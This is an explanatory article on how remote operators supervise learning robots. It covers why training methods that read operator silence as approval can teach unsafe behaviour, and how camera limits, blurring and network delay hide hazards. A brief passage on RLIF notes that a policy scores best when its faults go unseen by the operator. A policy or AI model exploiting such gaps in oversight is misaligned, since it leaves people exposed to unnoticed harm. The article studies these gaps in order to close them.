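# What teleoperators cannot see when judging robot behavior

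## Remote supervision of a learning robot and the meaning given to silence

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance, usually through cameras on the robot, a network link and a hand controller. Robotics laboratories and companies also use it to teach robots to work on their own. A person first drives the robot through a task many times. A program called a policy learns from those recordings how to turn the robot's sensor readings into actions. The policy then runs the robot while the person watches. When the robot goes wrong, the person takes control, corrects the problem and hands control back. The correction becomes part of the data for the next round of training.

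The operator is the person watching the robot. A takeover is when the operator replaces the policy's actions with their own or stops the robot. Silence is the rest of the time, when the operator leaves the policy in control, and a silent segment is a short recorded stretch of it. Silence is plentiful and easy to collect, and many training methods treat it as implicit approval, meaning a sign that the robot was doing well enough. Whether that interpretation is right depends on what the operator could perceive. Someone standing next to a robot arm can hear a motor strain or walk around to look behind a box, while an operator in another building has only what the link transmits.

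The arrangement is already in use outside the laboratory. Fortune (2026) reported that 1X, which sells the $20,000 household humanoid Neo, has an employee in a virtual-reality (VR) headset control the robot and see through its cameras when a customer wants a harder chore done, such as vacuuming. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) describes a fleet of 16 two-armed robots with a shared policy, which trained on both autonomous operation and human interventions and reached an average success rate of 95% over eight tasks.

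### The operator's station

In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) built a remote supervision station from only a web browser and a smartphone. The browser shows a video stream of the robot's workspace. One button on the phone pauses or resumes the policy. Holding down another gives the operator control, and the robot's hand then follows the phone's movements. The robot arm was simulated on a cloud server because pandemic rules kept the team from using their real arms. The system stores each episode and labels the steps at which the human was in control.

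Stations for two-armed robots and humanoids add cameras and often give the operator a headset. The TeleAvatar robot in *Gaze Prompts* (2026), by Zhou, Yan and colleagues, has a stereo camera on its head and a camera at each wrist. The operator sees the head camera's view in a VR headset and moves the arms with two hand controllers. Each recorded frame contains all three camera views and the joint readings.

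Designers of teleoperation stations choose different places to display camera images. *Spatial Memory for Out-of-Vision Manipulation in Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes a station that shows the head and wrist camera feeds on an ordinary monitor instead of in the headset, to reduce delay. *Learning to Grasp Anything by Playing with Random Toys* (2025) describes a setup for the Unitree H1-2 humanoid that shows a two-dimensional view from the head camera in an Apple Vision Pro.

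The operator's feed is everything that reaches the operator (video, sound, and any force signals or status readings). The robot usually records more than this. *Fauna Sprout* (Fauna Robotics Team, 2026) presents Sprout, a one-metre-tall humanoid that streams video and audio to the operator's headset and exchanges control and state messages with it. Sprout's logging software also captures synchronized telemetry, events and sensor streams, which engineers can inspect and replay later. An engineer replaying the log can therefore know more about a moment than the operator did at the time.

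In one simulated task in the study by Mandlekar and colleagues, the robot had to fit a pod into a coffee machine. Its policy received the exact positions of the pod and the holder, and a yes-or-no signal for contact between pod, holder and gripper fingers. The operator had a video stream and had to judge contact by eye.

### One round of human-gated learning

In human-gated learning the person decides when control changes hands, whereas in robot-gated methods the robot asks for help, typically when its own estimate of risk or uncertainty crosses a threshold. The standard human-gated method, HG-DAgger (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), addresses a weakness of plain imitation. A policy that only copies demonstrations makes small errors, which carry the robot into situations that no demonstration covered, where it makes larger ones. An older method, DAgger, dealt with this by asking an expert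 for the right action at every state the policy visited. Kelly and colleagues argued that people label badly when they are not fully in control of the machine, and proposed letting them take the controls outright.

Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, give representative numbers for a present-day tabletop arm, with HG-DAgger as their baseline. They trained a base policy on 45 demonstrations of a task such as putting a can into a cupboard. The policy then attempted the task 15 times while an operator watched, holding a VR controller. When the operator judged the robot was going wrong, they took over, corrected it and gave control back. The team added the corrections to the data, retrained the policy and used the new version in the next round, for five rounds in total.

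The formal description of HG-DAgger assumes that the human operator knows the full state of the robot and its surroundings, x, while the policy observes only part of it. Kelly and colleagues justify this on the ground that people have many channels of information that a policy lacks. They write the operator's decision to take over as a function g(x), which is 0 while x lies in a "permitted set" of states that the operator regards as safe and 1 outside it. The policy acts when g is 0, and the human acts when it is 1. The assumption was fair for their experiment, in which the expert steered a test car and could see the road and the obstacles. They warn in a footnote that the method does not suit domains where the expert cannot quickly identify and react to unsafe situations.

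### What training methods do with silence

HG-DAgger adds only the steps under human control to its training set, so it doesn't treat an operator's silence as approval. An operator who misses a hazard adds no false label, but the policy goes without a correction. Silence can still affect the method's safety threshold. Kelly and colleagues represent the policy as a group of neural networks, log how strongly the networks disagree at each takeover, and set the threshold to the average of the last quarter of those readings, which leaves out any hazard that didn't prompt a takeover.

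Mandlekar and colleagues argued against discarding the silent steps, those the robot took without intervention, because a policy retrained without them can change so much that it makes a new set of mistakes. They kept these steps and drew each training batch half from takeovers and half from silent steps. On the coffee task, with three operators, the final success rate was 87.5%, against 69.6% for HG-DAgger, which discards silent steps. On a task of threading a rod through a ring, with one operator, it was 87.3% against 75.3%. Keeping the silent steps without rebalancing the batches gave 74.7% on the threading task, no better than discarding them. Mandlekar and colleagues kept the silent steps to hold the new policy close to the old one, and did not claim that those steps were good. But the training objective is the same for a silent step as for a demonstration, so the policy learns to repeat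 whatever it did while nobody intervened.

Other designs make finer distinctions about what silence means. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a system called Sirius uses the history of interventions to estimate trust and weights its training samples accordingly. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) replaces copying with reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns to collect as much reward as it can. The step just before a takeover earns −1 and every other step earns 0. Because 0 is the highest possible reward, a policy scores best when nobody interrupts it, whether because it behaves well or because its faults do not show. Luo and colleagues say that, for this to work, the choice of when to intervene has to correlate with how poor the policy is.

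In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) start from the fact that operators often take over late. They model an operator who takes over once the total error in a recent window exceeds a tolerance. They then train a cost function by comparing recorded segments, assuming that a segment that ended in a takeover has a higher cost than a silent segment that the operator watched with the same or a stricter tolerance. Silence therefore puts an upper limit on how bad a segment was, but they accept that silent segments may still contain unsafe actions. Their correction for lateness relies on operators knowing in hindsight roughly how late they were, which is plausible if they eventually saw the fault but impossible if they never did.

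There is also some evidence from real hardware that segments where the operator stayed silent can be poor training data. In simulation, Smith and colleagues followed the half-and-half recipe and included autonomous segments. On the real arm, training on segments without a takeover lowered performance, probably because the robot performed worse on its own than it had in simulation, and they used the original demonstrations instead. Experienced demonstrators had watched those autonomous segments without intervening. The segments were not necessarily unsafe, since training on hesitant or clumsy motion could have the same effect, but the result weakens the idea that whatever an operator tolerates is worth learning from.

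### Expert Intervention Learning

The most explicit use of silence is in Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Learning from Interventions* and set out at length in *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021). It rests on three assumptions about the expert, which is their word for the operator:

1. The expert regards some region G of states and actions as good enough.
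2. While the robot is in G, the expert does not intervene, even if the expert would have acted differently.
3. As soon as the robot leaves G, the expert takes over and brings it back.

The assumption of immediate takeover gives silence its meaning. If every departure from G brings a takeover, the absence of a takeover proves that the robot never left G. If some departures bring no takeover, silence is only evidence that the robot stayed in G, and its strength depends on how likely the expert was to catch a departure.

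EIL learns a cost Q(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and the policy picks the action with the lowest cost. A threshold B separates acceptable costs from unacceptable ones. Spencer and colleagues set B to 0, since only the ordering matters. Each episode consists of the policy's run and, if the expert takes over, the expert's recovery. The method sorts the steps into three groups, which may overlap, and applies a separate constraint on Q to each group.

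| Group | Steps in the group | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Good enough | The policy's steps until shortly before the takeover | Q(s,a) ≤ B |
| Bad | The policy's last steps before the takeover and, where the recovery is slow, the expert's first steps | Q(s,a) > B |
| Intervention | All steps under expert control | Q(s,a) < Q(s,a′) for every other action a′ |

Training turns the constraints into penalties. The penalty is max(0, Q − B) for a good-enough step and max(0, B − Q) for a bad one, so it is zero when Q is on the correct side of the threshold and grows with distance on the wrong side. A separately weighted term penalizes any departure from the expert's choice during recoveries. After each round, the method refits Q to the data from all rounds so far. The constraint for silence is looser than copying because it only requires the action's Q to stay below the threshold, so the policy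 can still prefer another action.

Spencer and colleagues had to choose how many steps before a takeover to count as bad. They chose the last 15, about three metres of driving, because the car's controller planned 15 steps ahead and this was usually much longer than the expert's reaction time. They counted all earlier steps as good enough, including the origin of any mistake that took more than 15 steps to become visible.

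They also built a small example of what a method loses when it discards silence. At a fork, the robot can go left or right. Going left leads to a bad state, where the expert takes over and shows the way out. A policy trained only on the recovery can copy the recovery perfectly and still turn left every time, because its data contains nothing about the fork.

The physical test of EIL was modest and is now mostly of historical interest. A one-tenth-scale car had to learn a sharp right turn without collisions. Every method started from the same very bad settings and one complete demonstration. EIL needed 311 steps of expert control before its policy consistently avoided collisions, while HG-DAgger needed 223, but EIL's car then drove more smoothly. On jerkiness, a measure of how abruptly the steering angle changes, EIL's final policy scored 0.0135, HG-DAgger's 0.0217 and the human driver 0.0114.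 Spencer and colleagues attributed HG-DAgger's weaving to its data, which consisted largely of abrupt recoveries. EIL's data also included the smooth stretches in which the expert had not intervened.

Those stretches explain why silence is so attractive as data. Of EIL's 1,120 steps, about 800 were under the policy's control, and the expert only had to watch. The evidence for the size of the benefit is thin, because it comes from one car on one turn, with an expert instructed to be as consistent as possible. That consistency is hard to get elsewhere. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, borrowed EIL's account of good and bad states for a speed-control function in cars, but decided against this type of learning because average drivers can't be expected to intervene consistently.

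### From hazard to takeover

EIL defines "good enough" over the robot's true state and action, but a remote operator never has the true state and must judge from the video feed. Two situations that look alike in the feed will get the same response, even if one lies inside G and the other outside. Suppose a gripper holds a glass with a safe force in one episode and with a force about to crack it in another, and the video is identical. An operator who leaves both alone has labeled both Q(s,a) ≤ B. More skill or closer attention would not help, because the video does not show the difference in force.

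HG-DAgger's formulation allowed for the robot having less information than the human. When the operator is remote, the robot can instead have more, as it did with the contact signals in the coffee task.

For a hazard to end in a useful takeover, it has to pass six steps in order:

1. Sensed. A camera, microphone or other sensor picks up evidence of the hazard.
2. Sent. The evidence travels over the link and does not stay in the robot's log.
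3. Shown. The station presents it on the screen, in the headset or through the controller, clearly enough to use.
4. Noticed. The operator is attending to it.
5. Judged unsafe. The operator recognizes a danger that needs a response.
6. Acted on in time. The operator's command reaches the robot before the harm happens.

Noticing and judging depend on the person, and even someone standing beside the machine can fail at either. Zhu and colleagues found that their human expert sometimes watched the simulated agent drift into a mistake, perhaps waiting to see whether it would recover. Distance interferes with the other four steps. The operator relies on the robot's sensors instead of their own senses, the link and the station pass on only part of what those sensors register, and delay leaves less time to respond. Time can be short even without a slow link. In some of the runs that Zhu and colleagues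 collected, the expert took control too late to prevent a crash.

An unseen hazard is unsafe behavior for which the operator's feed gave no usable evidence in time to act. Either the sensors missed the evidence, the link didn't send it, the display didn't show it, or it appeared too late for a takeover to help. If the operator doesn't take over, the segment is silent in the training data, like any other without a takeover, and EIL applies the same constraint, Q(s,a) ≤ B, to its steps as to safe ones.

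## Limited camera viewpoints

A camera reveals a hazard only if the hazard is in the frame, is unobstructed and covers enough pixels to be recognized. Even then, a flat image leaves out most information about distance, and a station with several cameras may show only one view at a time. These limits need different remedies, and changing the camera to fix one can make another worse.

### Outside the frame

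Human vision covers about 210° from side to side, according to Almeida, Menezes and Dias (2020), in *Interface Transparency Issues in Teleoperation*, a review of how interfaces limit what remote operators perceive. Most robot cameras cover far less. Engineers often express a camera's focal length f in pixels, because the width w of an object in the image is then

w = f × W / Z,

where W is the object's real width and Z its distance from the camera. A camera with a focal length of 600 pixels and an image 640 pixels wide covers about 56°. At a distance of 1 m it takes in a strip 1.07 m across, so a hand resting on the table 60 cm to one side of the center does not appear at all.

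The review calls this the "keyhole" effect and collects measurements of how much it hurts performance. In one rover experiment, people drove 40% faster on average with a 200° view than with a 40° view. In another experiment, with a simulated ground vehicle, widening the view from 30° to 60° reduced collisions. Operators usually make up for a narrow view by moving the camera around. This works for a driver, who knows to look left before turning left. Someone supervising a learned policy has to guess where the robot will go next, and has little reason to look away from the task unless something already seems wrong.

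*ViewVR* (Erkhov, Belov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a camera that turns with the operator's head makes it easier to control a small robot arm. Nine participants wore a VR headset and used the arm to put a motor in a box, pull a connector out of its socket and pour cereal from a tube. They could switch between a webcam on the gripper and a camera on a motorized mount, which either followed their head movements or stayed fixed at a good general view of the workspace. The average success rate was 77.78% with the movable camera and 62.96% with the fixed one. If each participant tried each task once, those figures correspond to 21 and 17 successes out of 27.

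The experiment also provides little evidence about hazards outside the frame, because all the objects lay within the fixed camera's view. Erkhov and colleagues point out that they therefore did not test the benefit of a wider view. The movable camera may have helped participants by giving them a better angle on the object, but not by revealing something the fixed camera had missed. Participants also rated the movable camera slightly higher for mental demand, effort and frustration, and some felt motion sick while using it.

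In the same study, the most frequent cause of emergency stops was the arm colliding with itself. Participants had trouble keeping track of the arm's shape and reach while they concentrated on the object, and the team began telling operators to check the arm's configuration regularly through the head camera. A supervisor who watches only the gripper can also lose track of the elbow.

### Blocked by the arm or the load

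Even a camera with a wide view cannot show a hazard behind an obstruction, and the obstruction is often the robot itself. In the cereal task, which only highly experienced participants completed, the gripper camera was too close to the target container to show it properly, and the arm's joints often blocked part of the head camera's view. Erkhov and colleagues plan to add a third camera.

In *TriPilot-FF*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment around a blocked view. Their robot has two arms on a wheeled base, with one camera on its head and one on each wrist. The operator moves the arms with a matching pair of "leader" arms and drives the base with a foot pedal. In the BlindCarry task, the robot carries a bulky box between scattered bins. The box hides nearby obstacles from the head camera, and the wrist cameras mostly show the grip and the surface of the box, so the operator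 has no good view of the gap between the robot and the bins.

The base also carries a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The software checks how much free space the lidar has found in the direction the operator is steering. When that falls below about half a metre, motors in the pedal push back against the operator's foot, though the operator can override the resistance.

| Task | Feedback | Success | Average collisions | Time |
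|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlindCarry | Full system | 100% | 0.00 | 131 s |
| BlindCarry | No pedal resistance | 55% | 1.00 | 150 s |
| Long bar through a narrow doorway | Full system | 100% | 0.00 | 16 s |
| Long bar through a narrow doorway | No pedal resistance | 75% | 0.30 | 48 s |

Without the resistance, operators averaged one collision per run in the box task with all three cameras working. The robot's lidar readings contained the information that would have prevented those collisions. In a separate study with 14 participants, the average workload score for the box task was 30.7 with the full system and 58.7 without pedal feedback. Li and colleagues caution that each comparison removes one part from an interface whose parts work together, so the differences do not measure the exact value of a single signal.

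The TriPilot-FF paper also reports unsafe demonstrations in two other tasks. With ordinary teleoperation and no force feedback, 17% of the recorded demonstrations were unsafe for carrying laundry and 4% for moving a clothes hanger, compared with none using TriPilot-FF. The paper gives these figures only as background, not as a matched comparison. Still, unsafe motion got into the data even though people were driving the robot in every demonstration.

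The pedal would help less when the operator is supervising a learned policy, because it pushes back against the direction in which the operator is steering, and a supervising operator is not steering. If a policy carried the same box toward the same bin, the operator would have only the blocked video, unless the designers also linked the pedal to the policy's commands.

### Lost depth

A single camera records direction well but distance poorly. For example, in a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels, a gripper 10 cm wide at a distance of 1 m appears 600 × 0.10 / 1.00 = 60 pixels wide. If the gripper moves 2 cm toward the camera, its width becomes 600 × 0.10 / 0.98 ≈ 61.2 pixels, an increase of 1.2 pixels. A gripper touching an object 1 m away therefore looks nearly the same as one 2 cm in front of the object.

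The same 2 cm to the side would shift the gripper by 12 pixels. For small movements, the ratio between the two changes is simply W/Z, the gripper's width divided by its distance, which here is one tenth. A sharper camera increases both numbers but leaves the ratio alone. Changing the camera's position works better:

| Camera arrangement | Change in the image for a 2 cm gap |
|---|---|
| One camera in front, 1 m away | 1.2 pixels in width |
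| Two cameras in front, 6 cm apart, 1 m away | 0.7 pixels in the offset between their images |
| One camera in front, 30 cm away | 14 pixels in width |
| One camera at the side, 1 m away | 12 pixels between gripper and object |

The stereo figure looks worse than the single camera's, but stereo is easier to use because a viewer can compare the offsets of the gripper and the object at one moment. Judging from width alone requires remembering how wide the gripper should look. Shadows, movement and one object covering another also give clues, but these vary from scene to scene, and a policy that approaches an object straight along the camera's line of sight provides few of them.

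Automated judges of robot behavior also make errors of this kind. *FailBench* (2026) tests whether AI models that interpret images can tell if a robot has succeeded. In one recording, the robot was supposed to put grapes in a box. One camera view made the grapes appear to be between the gripper's jaws, while two others showed them still on the table. A model given all three views concluded that the gripper held the grapes. This example comes from an informal inspection of errors and involves a machine judge, but the first view would have been just as misleading to a human operator. People have made a similar mistake about a simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

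The same ambiguity can also cause a false alarm. *FRAMES* (2026) describes an automated monitor for a humanoid robot that classified 94 of 100 trials correctly. In one error, it reported a failure after the robot had put down a box properly, because the box still appeared to be in the robot's hands. A supervisor who makes that error takes over unnecessarily. This wastes time but leaves a record of the takeover that someone can check, whereas mistaking a missed grasp for a good one leaves no such record.

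People with poor depth information try to recover it by touch. In *Perception-Motion Coupling in Active Telepresence* (2022), Lin, Unni Krishnan and Li had 16 participants stack plastic cups with their own hands while seeing only through cameras on the head, the chest, both wrists and a tripod. Thick gloves dulled their sense of touch. When participants used the wrist camera on their main working hand, 15 of the 16 tapped a cup against the stack before letting go, but only two did with the head camera. They also felt around for cups more often with that wrist camera than with any other. A supervisor can't tap anything while the policy is in control, and must either accept the uncertainty or take over to find out.

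### Too few pixels

A hazard can be in the camera's view but too small to recognize. Almeida and colleagues put the sharpness of normal human vision at about 60 pixels per degree, while the camera in the example delivers about 10. At 1 m, a crack 1 mm wide covers 0.6 pixels and a 3 mm cable covers 1.8, so the operator may see neither, however good the screen is.

A longer lens puts more pixels on the target but narrows the view. If the focal length doubles to 1,200 pixels and the image stays 640 pixels wide, the crack covers 1.2 pixels and the view shrinks from 56° to about 30°. *Assessing the Marginal Utility of Exocentric Head Views in UMI-Style Large-FoV Wrist-Camera* (2026) describes this trade-off for robot policies. In an uncropped head view, the target covered only a small part of the image, and policies tended to finish slowly, retry more often or leave a poor result. A setup with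 no head camera and a cropped view put more pixels on nearby objects, but the target or goal was sometimes partly out of view at critical moments.

Operators who drive a robot themselves slow down when the display resolution is poor. In a rover study that Almeida and colleagues review, cutting the display from 1600 × 1200 pixels to 320 × 200 reduced average speed by 23% and increased the time operators spent stopped 69-fold. Operators had trouble telling obstacles apart and took longer to decide. A supervised policy runs at its own pace, however poorly the operator can see. Unless the station can slow or pause the policy, the operator has to judge small, blurred objects at that pace.

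### On a camera the operator has not selected

Adding cameras makes it less likely that a hazard is outside every camera's view, but someone still has to be looking at the right video. Zaman, ElSayed and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence for Navigation*, studied how people divide their attention between two cameras. Seventeen participants wearing VR headsets guided a four-legged robot through a foam-walled maze and photographed circles marked on the walls. A fixed camera at the front of the robot showed where the body was heading and how close the walls were. A second camera above its back could pan and tilt. The system sent participants only the selected camera's video.

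The participants moved the robot either with joysticks or by walking on a treadmill, and turned the movable camera either with a joystick or with their heads. Each participant completed three runs with every combination, for 204 runs in total.

| Moving the robot | Turning the camera | Wall contacts per run | Time in contact | Camera switches | Time on movable camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick | Joystick | 6.05 | 19.5 s | 6.4 | 63% |
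| Joystick | Head | 2.79 | 11.6 s | 1.6 | 83% |
| Treadmill | Joystick | 5.13 | 23.9 s | 7.5 | 65% |
| Treadmill | Head | 4.96 | 14.2 s | 1.9 | 85% |

Turning the camera with the head reduced the time spent in contact with the walls for both methods of moving the robot. It clearly reduced the number of contacts only for participants who drove with joysticks. Part of that improvement may have come from not having to toggle between moving the robot and moving the camera, which participants who used joysticks for both had to do. Runs with more camera switching also had more and longer contacts, but Zaman and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory and do not claim that the switching caused the contacts.

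Participants found between 98.8% and 99.8% of the circles in every condition, but they still touched the walls several times per run. Steering errors may account for many of those contacts. Even so, finding what they were told to look for is poor evidence that operators saw everything else.

For supervision, the time spent on each camera matters more than the number of collisions. With head control and joystick driving, participants had the fixed camera on for about 17% of the time. If a supervisor divided their time the same way, and a brief hazard appeared at a random moment on only the fixed camera, they would miss it about five times out of six because the link would not send what that camera had recorded.

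Showing every camera at once avoids that problem but gives the operator more to watch. Lin and colleagues displayed one view at a time because they expected several side by side to distract people and add to their mental load. But when participants could switch cameras by voice command, they said in interviews that frequent switching was tiring. With either arrangement, the operator can still miss the image that matters.

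### Cameras chosen for the policy

Teams usually choose a learning robot's cameras to suit the policy, and the operator sees the same images despite having different needs. A wrist camera gives the policy a large, close image of the fingers, which it has to place accurately. The policy receives all the camera images and joint readings together and can learn to combine them. The operator looks at one part of the display at a time and has to work out how the views fit together.

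The cup-stacking study suggests that people find wrist views hard to use. Participants kept turning their heads to look around even when the camera was on a hand and turning had no effect. With the camera on the assisting hand, they held that elbow in a fixed position for 83% of the task. Most said they did this on purpose, to remember where the camera was relative to their body. A supervisor can't hold a robot's wrist camera still in this way, because the policy moves the camera whenever it moves the arm. However, the participants were using their own hands, and people who watch robot wrist cameras every day may get better at it.

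Tests that compare cameras by the policy's success can also favor images poorly suited to a supervisor. The background in a head view takes up pixels that could show the policy its target, and *Assessing the Marginal Utility of Exocentric Head Views in UMI-Style Large-FoV Wrist-Camera* counts "irrelevant regions" among the weaknesses of the uncropped head view. But that background can show a supervisor a person walking up to the table or a cup near the robot's elbow. If a team crops the head image or removes the camera because the policy performs as well without it, the operator loses the best chance of seeing such things, and a success rate that counts only completed tasks will not reflect the loss.

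A movable head camera creates another problem if its images also go to the policy. An operator who turns the head to check on something changes the policy's input in the middle of the task, which may make the policy behave worse. A separate camera for the supervisor would avoid this, and so would a view that software reconstructs from the existing cameras.

### Driving a robot and noticing its errors

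Erkhov, Li, Zaman and their colleagues all measured how well people drive a robot, which may not predict how well they supervise an autonomous one. A driver knows where the gripper is supposed to go and can notice when it ends up somewhere else, whereas a supervisor often has to infer the policy's goal. But a supervisor has both hands free and can give the video their full attention. A camera arrangement that improves driving probably improves supervision too, though the benefit could be much larger or smaller.

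A few studies come closer to measuring whether people notice errors. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) trains an automated monitor on a policy's attempts at tasks on a physical robot, where an operator stopped the attempts that were failing. Only 9 to 14% of the recorded frames, about two seconds, came after the failure began. This gives an estimate of how quickly a person stops a failure they have recognized. It does not show what share of failures operators overlook, and the study did not compare camera views.

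*Why the face?* (2025) recorded people's reactions to 30 short videos to test whether a robot could use a bystander's reactions to detect its own mistakes. Ten videos showed robots failing, ten showed people failing and ten were controls without failures. The failures were visible in the videos, and at least one, a robot falling over while playing soccer, was very easy to notice. The participants were not supervising the robot or deciding whether to take over.

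None of these studies varies the camera view and counts how many of an autonomous robot's errors a human supervisor misses. Researchers could do this without much difficulty by replaying the same recorded runs through different sets of cameras, asking viewers to press a button when they would take over, and comparing the results with a list of errors compiled from all of the robot's sensors. They would also need to include runs without errors, because otherwise a viewer who pressed the button constantly would get a perfect score. Until someone runs this experiment, estimates of how much a camera view hides from supervisors will be based on driving studies and geometry.

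### Blurring for privacy

The operator of 1X's humanoid Neo sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head, at about adult eye level, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report on the robot. A laundry basket held in front of such a robot could hide a toddler or a pet, much as the box hid the bins in BlindCarry. 1X has also promised to limit what the operator sees to protect privacy, but press accounts differ on what the limits cover.

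DroneXL (2025) reports that the company blurs faces. Ynetnews' *NEO* also mentions faces, but only those of people who do not want to appear on video. The Jerusalem Post writes that whole figures can be blurred so that the operator cannot see them, and SMARTmania writes that the company promises to blur people in the picture. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* describes blurring people only as a possibility.

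How much of a person is blurred affects safety. Blurring the face hides signs of pain or alarm and makes it harder to tell whether the person has noticed the robot. Blurring the whole figure can also hide the hands, so the operator might know that someone is standing at the kitchen counter but not see that their fingers are in the drawer the robot is closing. If the policy receives the unblurred images, the robot has more information about the person than the operator does.

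Owners can also mark rooms such as bedrooms and bathrooms as off limits, which, unlike blurring, restricts where the robot goes. SMARTmania notes that the robot stays out of those rooms and so will not clean them either. It also can't hurt anyone there, and there is no robot behavior in those rooms for the operator to miss.

Blurring people in the camera feed hides information about them from the operator, and injuring a person is the worst thing a household robot is likely to do. How much is hidden may also vary between homes. Road to VR reports that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, describes privacy as a sliding scale on which the robot works better the more data its owner shares. If owners choose different settings, an operator reporting no problems while the robot works beside a person will be stronger evidence of safe behavior in some homes than in others. A training set that combines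 data from these homes would need to record which setting was on.

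## Transmission delay and degraded video

A camera that shows a hazard helps only if the video reaches the operator in time and is clear enough to use. The operator then needs time to react, and the robot keeps moving until the takeover command arrives and stops it. A poor connection can also blur the video, drop parts of it or freeze it.

### From hazard to stopped robot

The time from the start of a hazard to a stopped robot has four parts:

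total time = picture delay + human recognition and reaction + command delay + stopping time

Suppose these are 200 ms, 800 ms, 50 ms and 150 ms, or 1.2 s in total. A robot hand moving at 0.5 m/s keeps its full speed for the first 1.05 s and covers 52.5 cm. If it then brakes uniformly, it averages 0.25 m/s for the last 0.15 s and travels another 3.75 cm, stopping after about 56 cm in total.

If the hand starts moving toward a person's arm 40 cm away, it hits the arm after 0.8 s. An operator who reacts to the hand's first movement sends the takeover command at 1.0 s, just as the collision appears on the screen, and the command reaches the robot 0.25 s after the collision. If the arm were 55 cm away, the robot would already be braking, but the hand would still hit the arm at about 0.29 m/s. If the hand only brushes the arm and moves on, the operator may see no reason to take over, and the log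 then records no takeover.

Picture and command delays vary widely. Lv, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TeleMultiStream*, measured the time from an event in front of a robot's camera to its appearance in the operator's headset. Over a wired local network, this was typically 60 ms with one stereo camera and up to 94 ms with three streams at higher resolution. Commands took less than 2 ms to reach the robot. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports wireless network delays of about 100 ms from the operator to the vehicle and 300 ms back. Estimating the picture delay as half of that round trip would give 200 ms, which is 100 ms too low.

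The robot's response can add more delay than the network. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports a combined network and steering delay of up to 750 ms, and considers the vehicle safe to operate only below 20 km/h. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) lists two further sources of delay, the filters that smooth an operator's movements and the software that converts those movements into joint angles. It recommends working on filtering, the robot's motion and the video first, because speeding up a single part reduces the total delay only slightly.

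The human part of the delay is the hardest to estimate. *ExtremControl* (2026), a paper on humanoid teleoperation, gives a typical reaction time of about 200 ms. That suits someone waiting for a known event, such as a ping-pong ball coming over the net. A supervisor also has to recognize an unexpected fault and decide whether it justifies an interruption. The 800 ms in the example is an assumption and may be too short. In the study of robot failures described earlier, operators stopped an attempt about two seconds after it began to fail. If the whole sequence took two seconds, the hand in the example would travel about 96 cm.

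Varga and Haidegger argue in *Teleoperation Bottlenecks* that 5G networks can meet the needs of most teleoperation under favorable conditions, and that people and interfaces are now the main limit. The example partly supports them. Without network delay, the total would fall only from 1.2 s to 0.95 s, and the hand would still travel 44 cm. But a delay that is acceptable for driving a robot may be too long for supervising one. Varga and Haidegger accept up to 500 ms for care robots, and a hand moving at 0.5 m/s travels 25 cm in that time, not counting the operator's reaction time.

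### Measured effects on people driving robots

Most experiments on delay test people who are driving a robot. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten participants steer a simulated mobile robot with command delays from 0 to 500 ms. Speed and accuracy first fell significantly between 200 and 300 ms. Brain recordings showed signs of extra mental effort between 100 and 200 ms, so participants were probably working harder at delays too short to make their driving significantly worse. They also slowed the robot down to keep control of it, which a supervisor usually can't do.

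Performance on fast tasks drops at shorter delays. In *ExtremControl*, which used ten trials per task, the operator returned 80% of ping-pong balls through the robot at a delay of 54 ms, but only 30% at about 150 ms. In the 180 simulated lane-keeping runs in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026), the completion rate collapsed once the video delay passed a threshold somewhere between 150 and 225 ms. An automatic controller steered in these runs, so the result does not give a threshold for people.

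*Far Out* (Graf, 2024), a dissertation on remote driving, reviews older experiments. In one, a delay of 225 ms raised participants' error rate by 214% and their movement time by 64%. When the delay exceeds about one second, people tend to make a small movement, wait to see the result and then move again.

Slow tasks can tolerate much longer delays. In *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2026) had eight clinicians and eight engineering students make 480 attempts to steer a guidewire through a model of blood vessels, under 15 network conditions. With a one-way delay of 15 ms, 30 of 32 attempts succeeded, and the result was the same with 300 ms. The task probably explains much of the difference, because a guidewire, unlike a ping-pong ball, stays where it is while the operator waits. It is therefore useful for a supervisor to know how far a hazard can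 develop during the delay.

In *VISTA*, Deng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) simulated five kinds of connection, degrading only the video and sending the commands over a fast, stable link. Fifteen trained operators used a robot arm to place four small objects on pegs within five minutes, for a total of 375 trials.

| Connection | One-way video delay | Packet loss | Freezes per minute | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
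| Hospital network | 3 ms | 0.01% | 0.0 | 97% |
| Urban 5G | 35 ms | 0.5% | 1.1 | 79% |
| Low-orbit satellite | 30 ms | 1.5% | 3.4 | 71% |
| Rural 4G | 150 ms | 2% | 4.5 | 35% |
| High-orbit satellite | 600 ms | 0.5% | 5.1 | 12% |

The two satellite links and rural 4G had similar average picture quality on a standard pixel-by-pixel measure, but their success rates ranged from 12% to 71%. With the high-orbit satellite, operators kept correcting positions that were already out of date, and 69% of trials ran out of time. On rural 4G, they often lost sight of the instrument's tip. The average picture-quality score did not distinguish these problems. Because the connections differed in several ways, the experiment cannot show how much of the harm to performance came from delay alone.

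### Video faults that operators notice or miss

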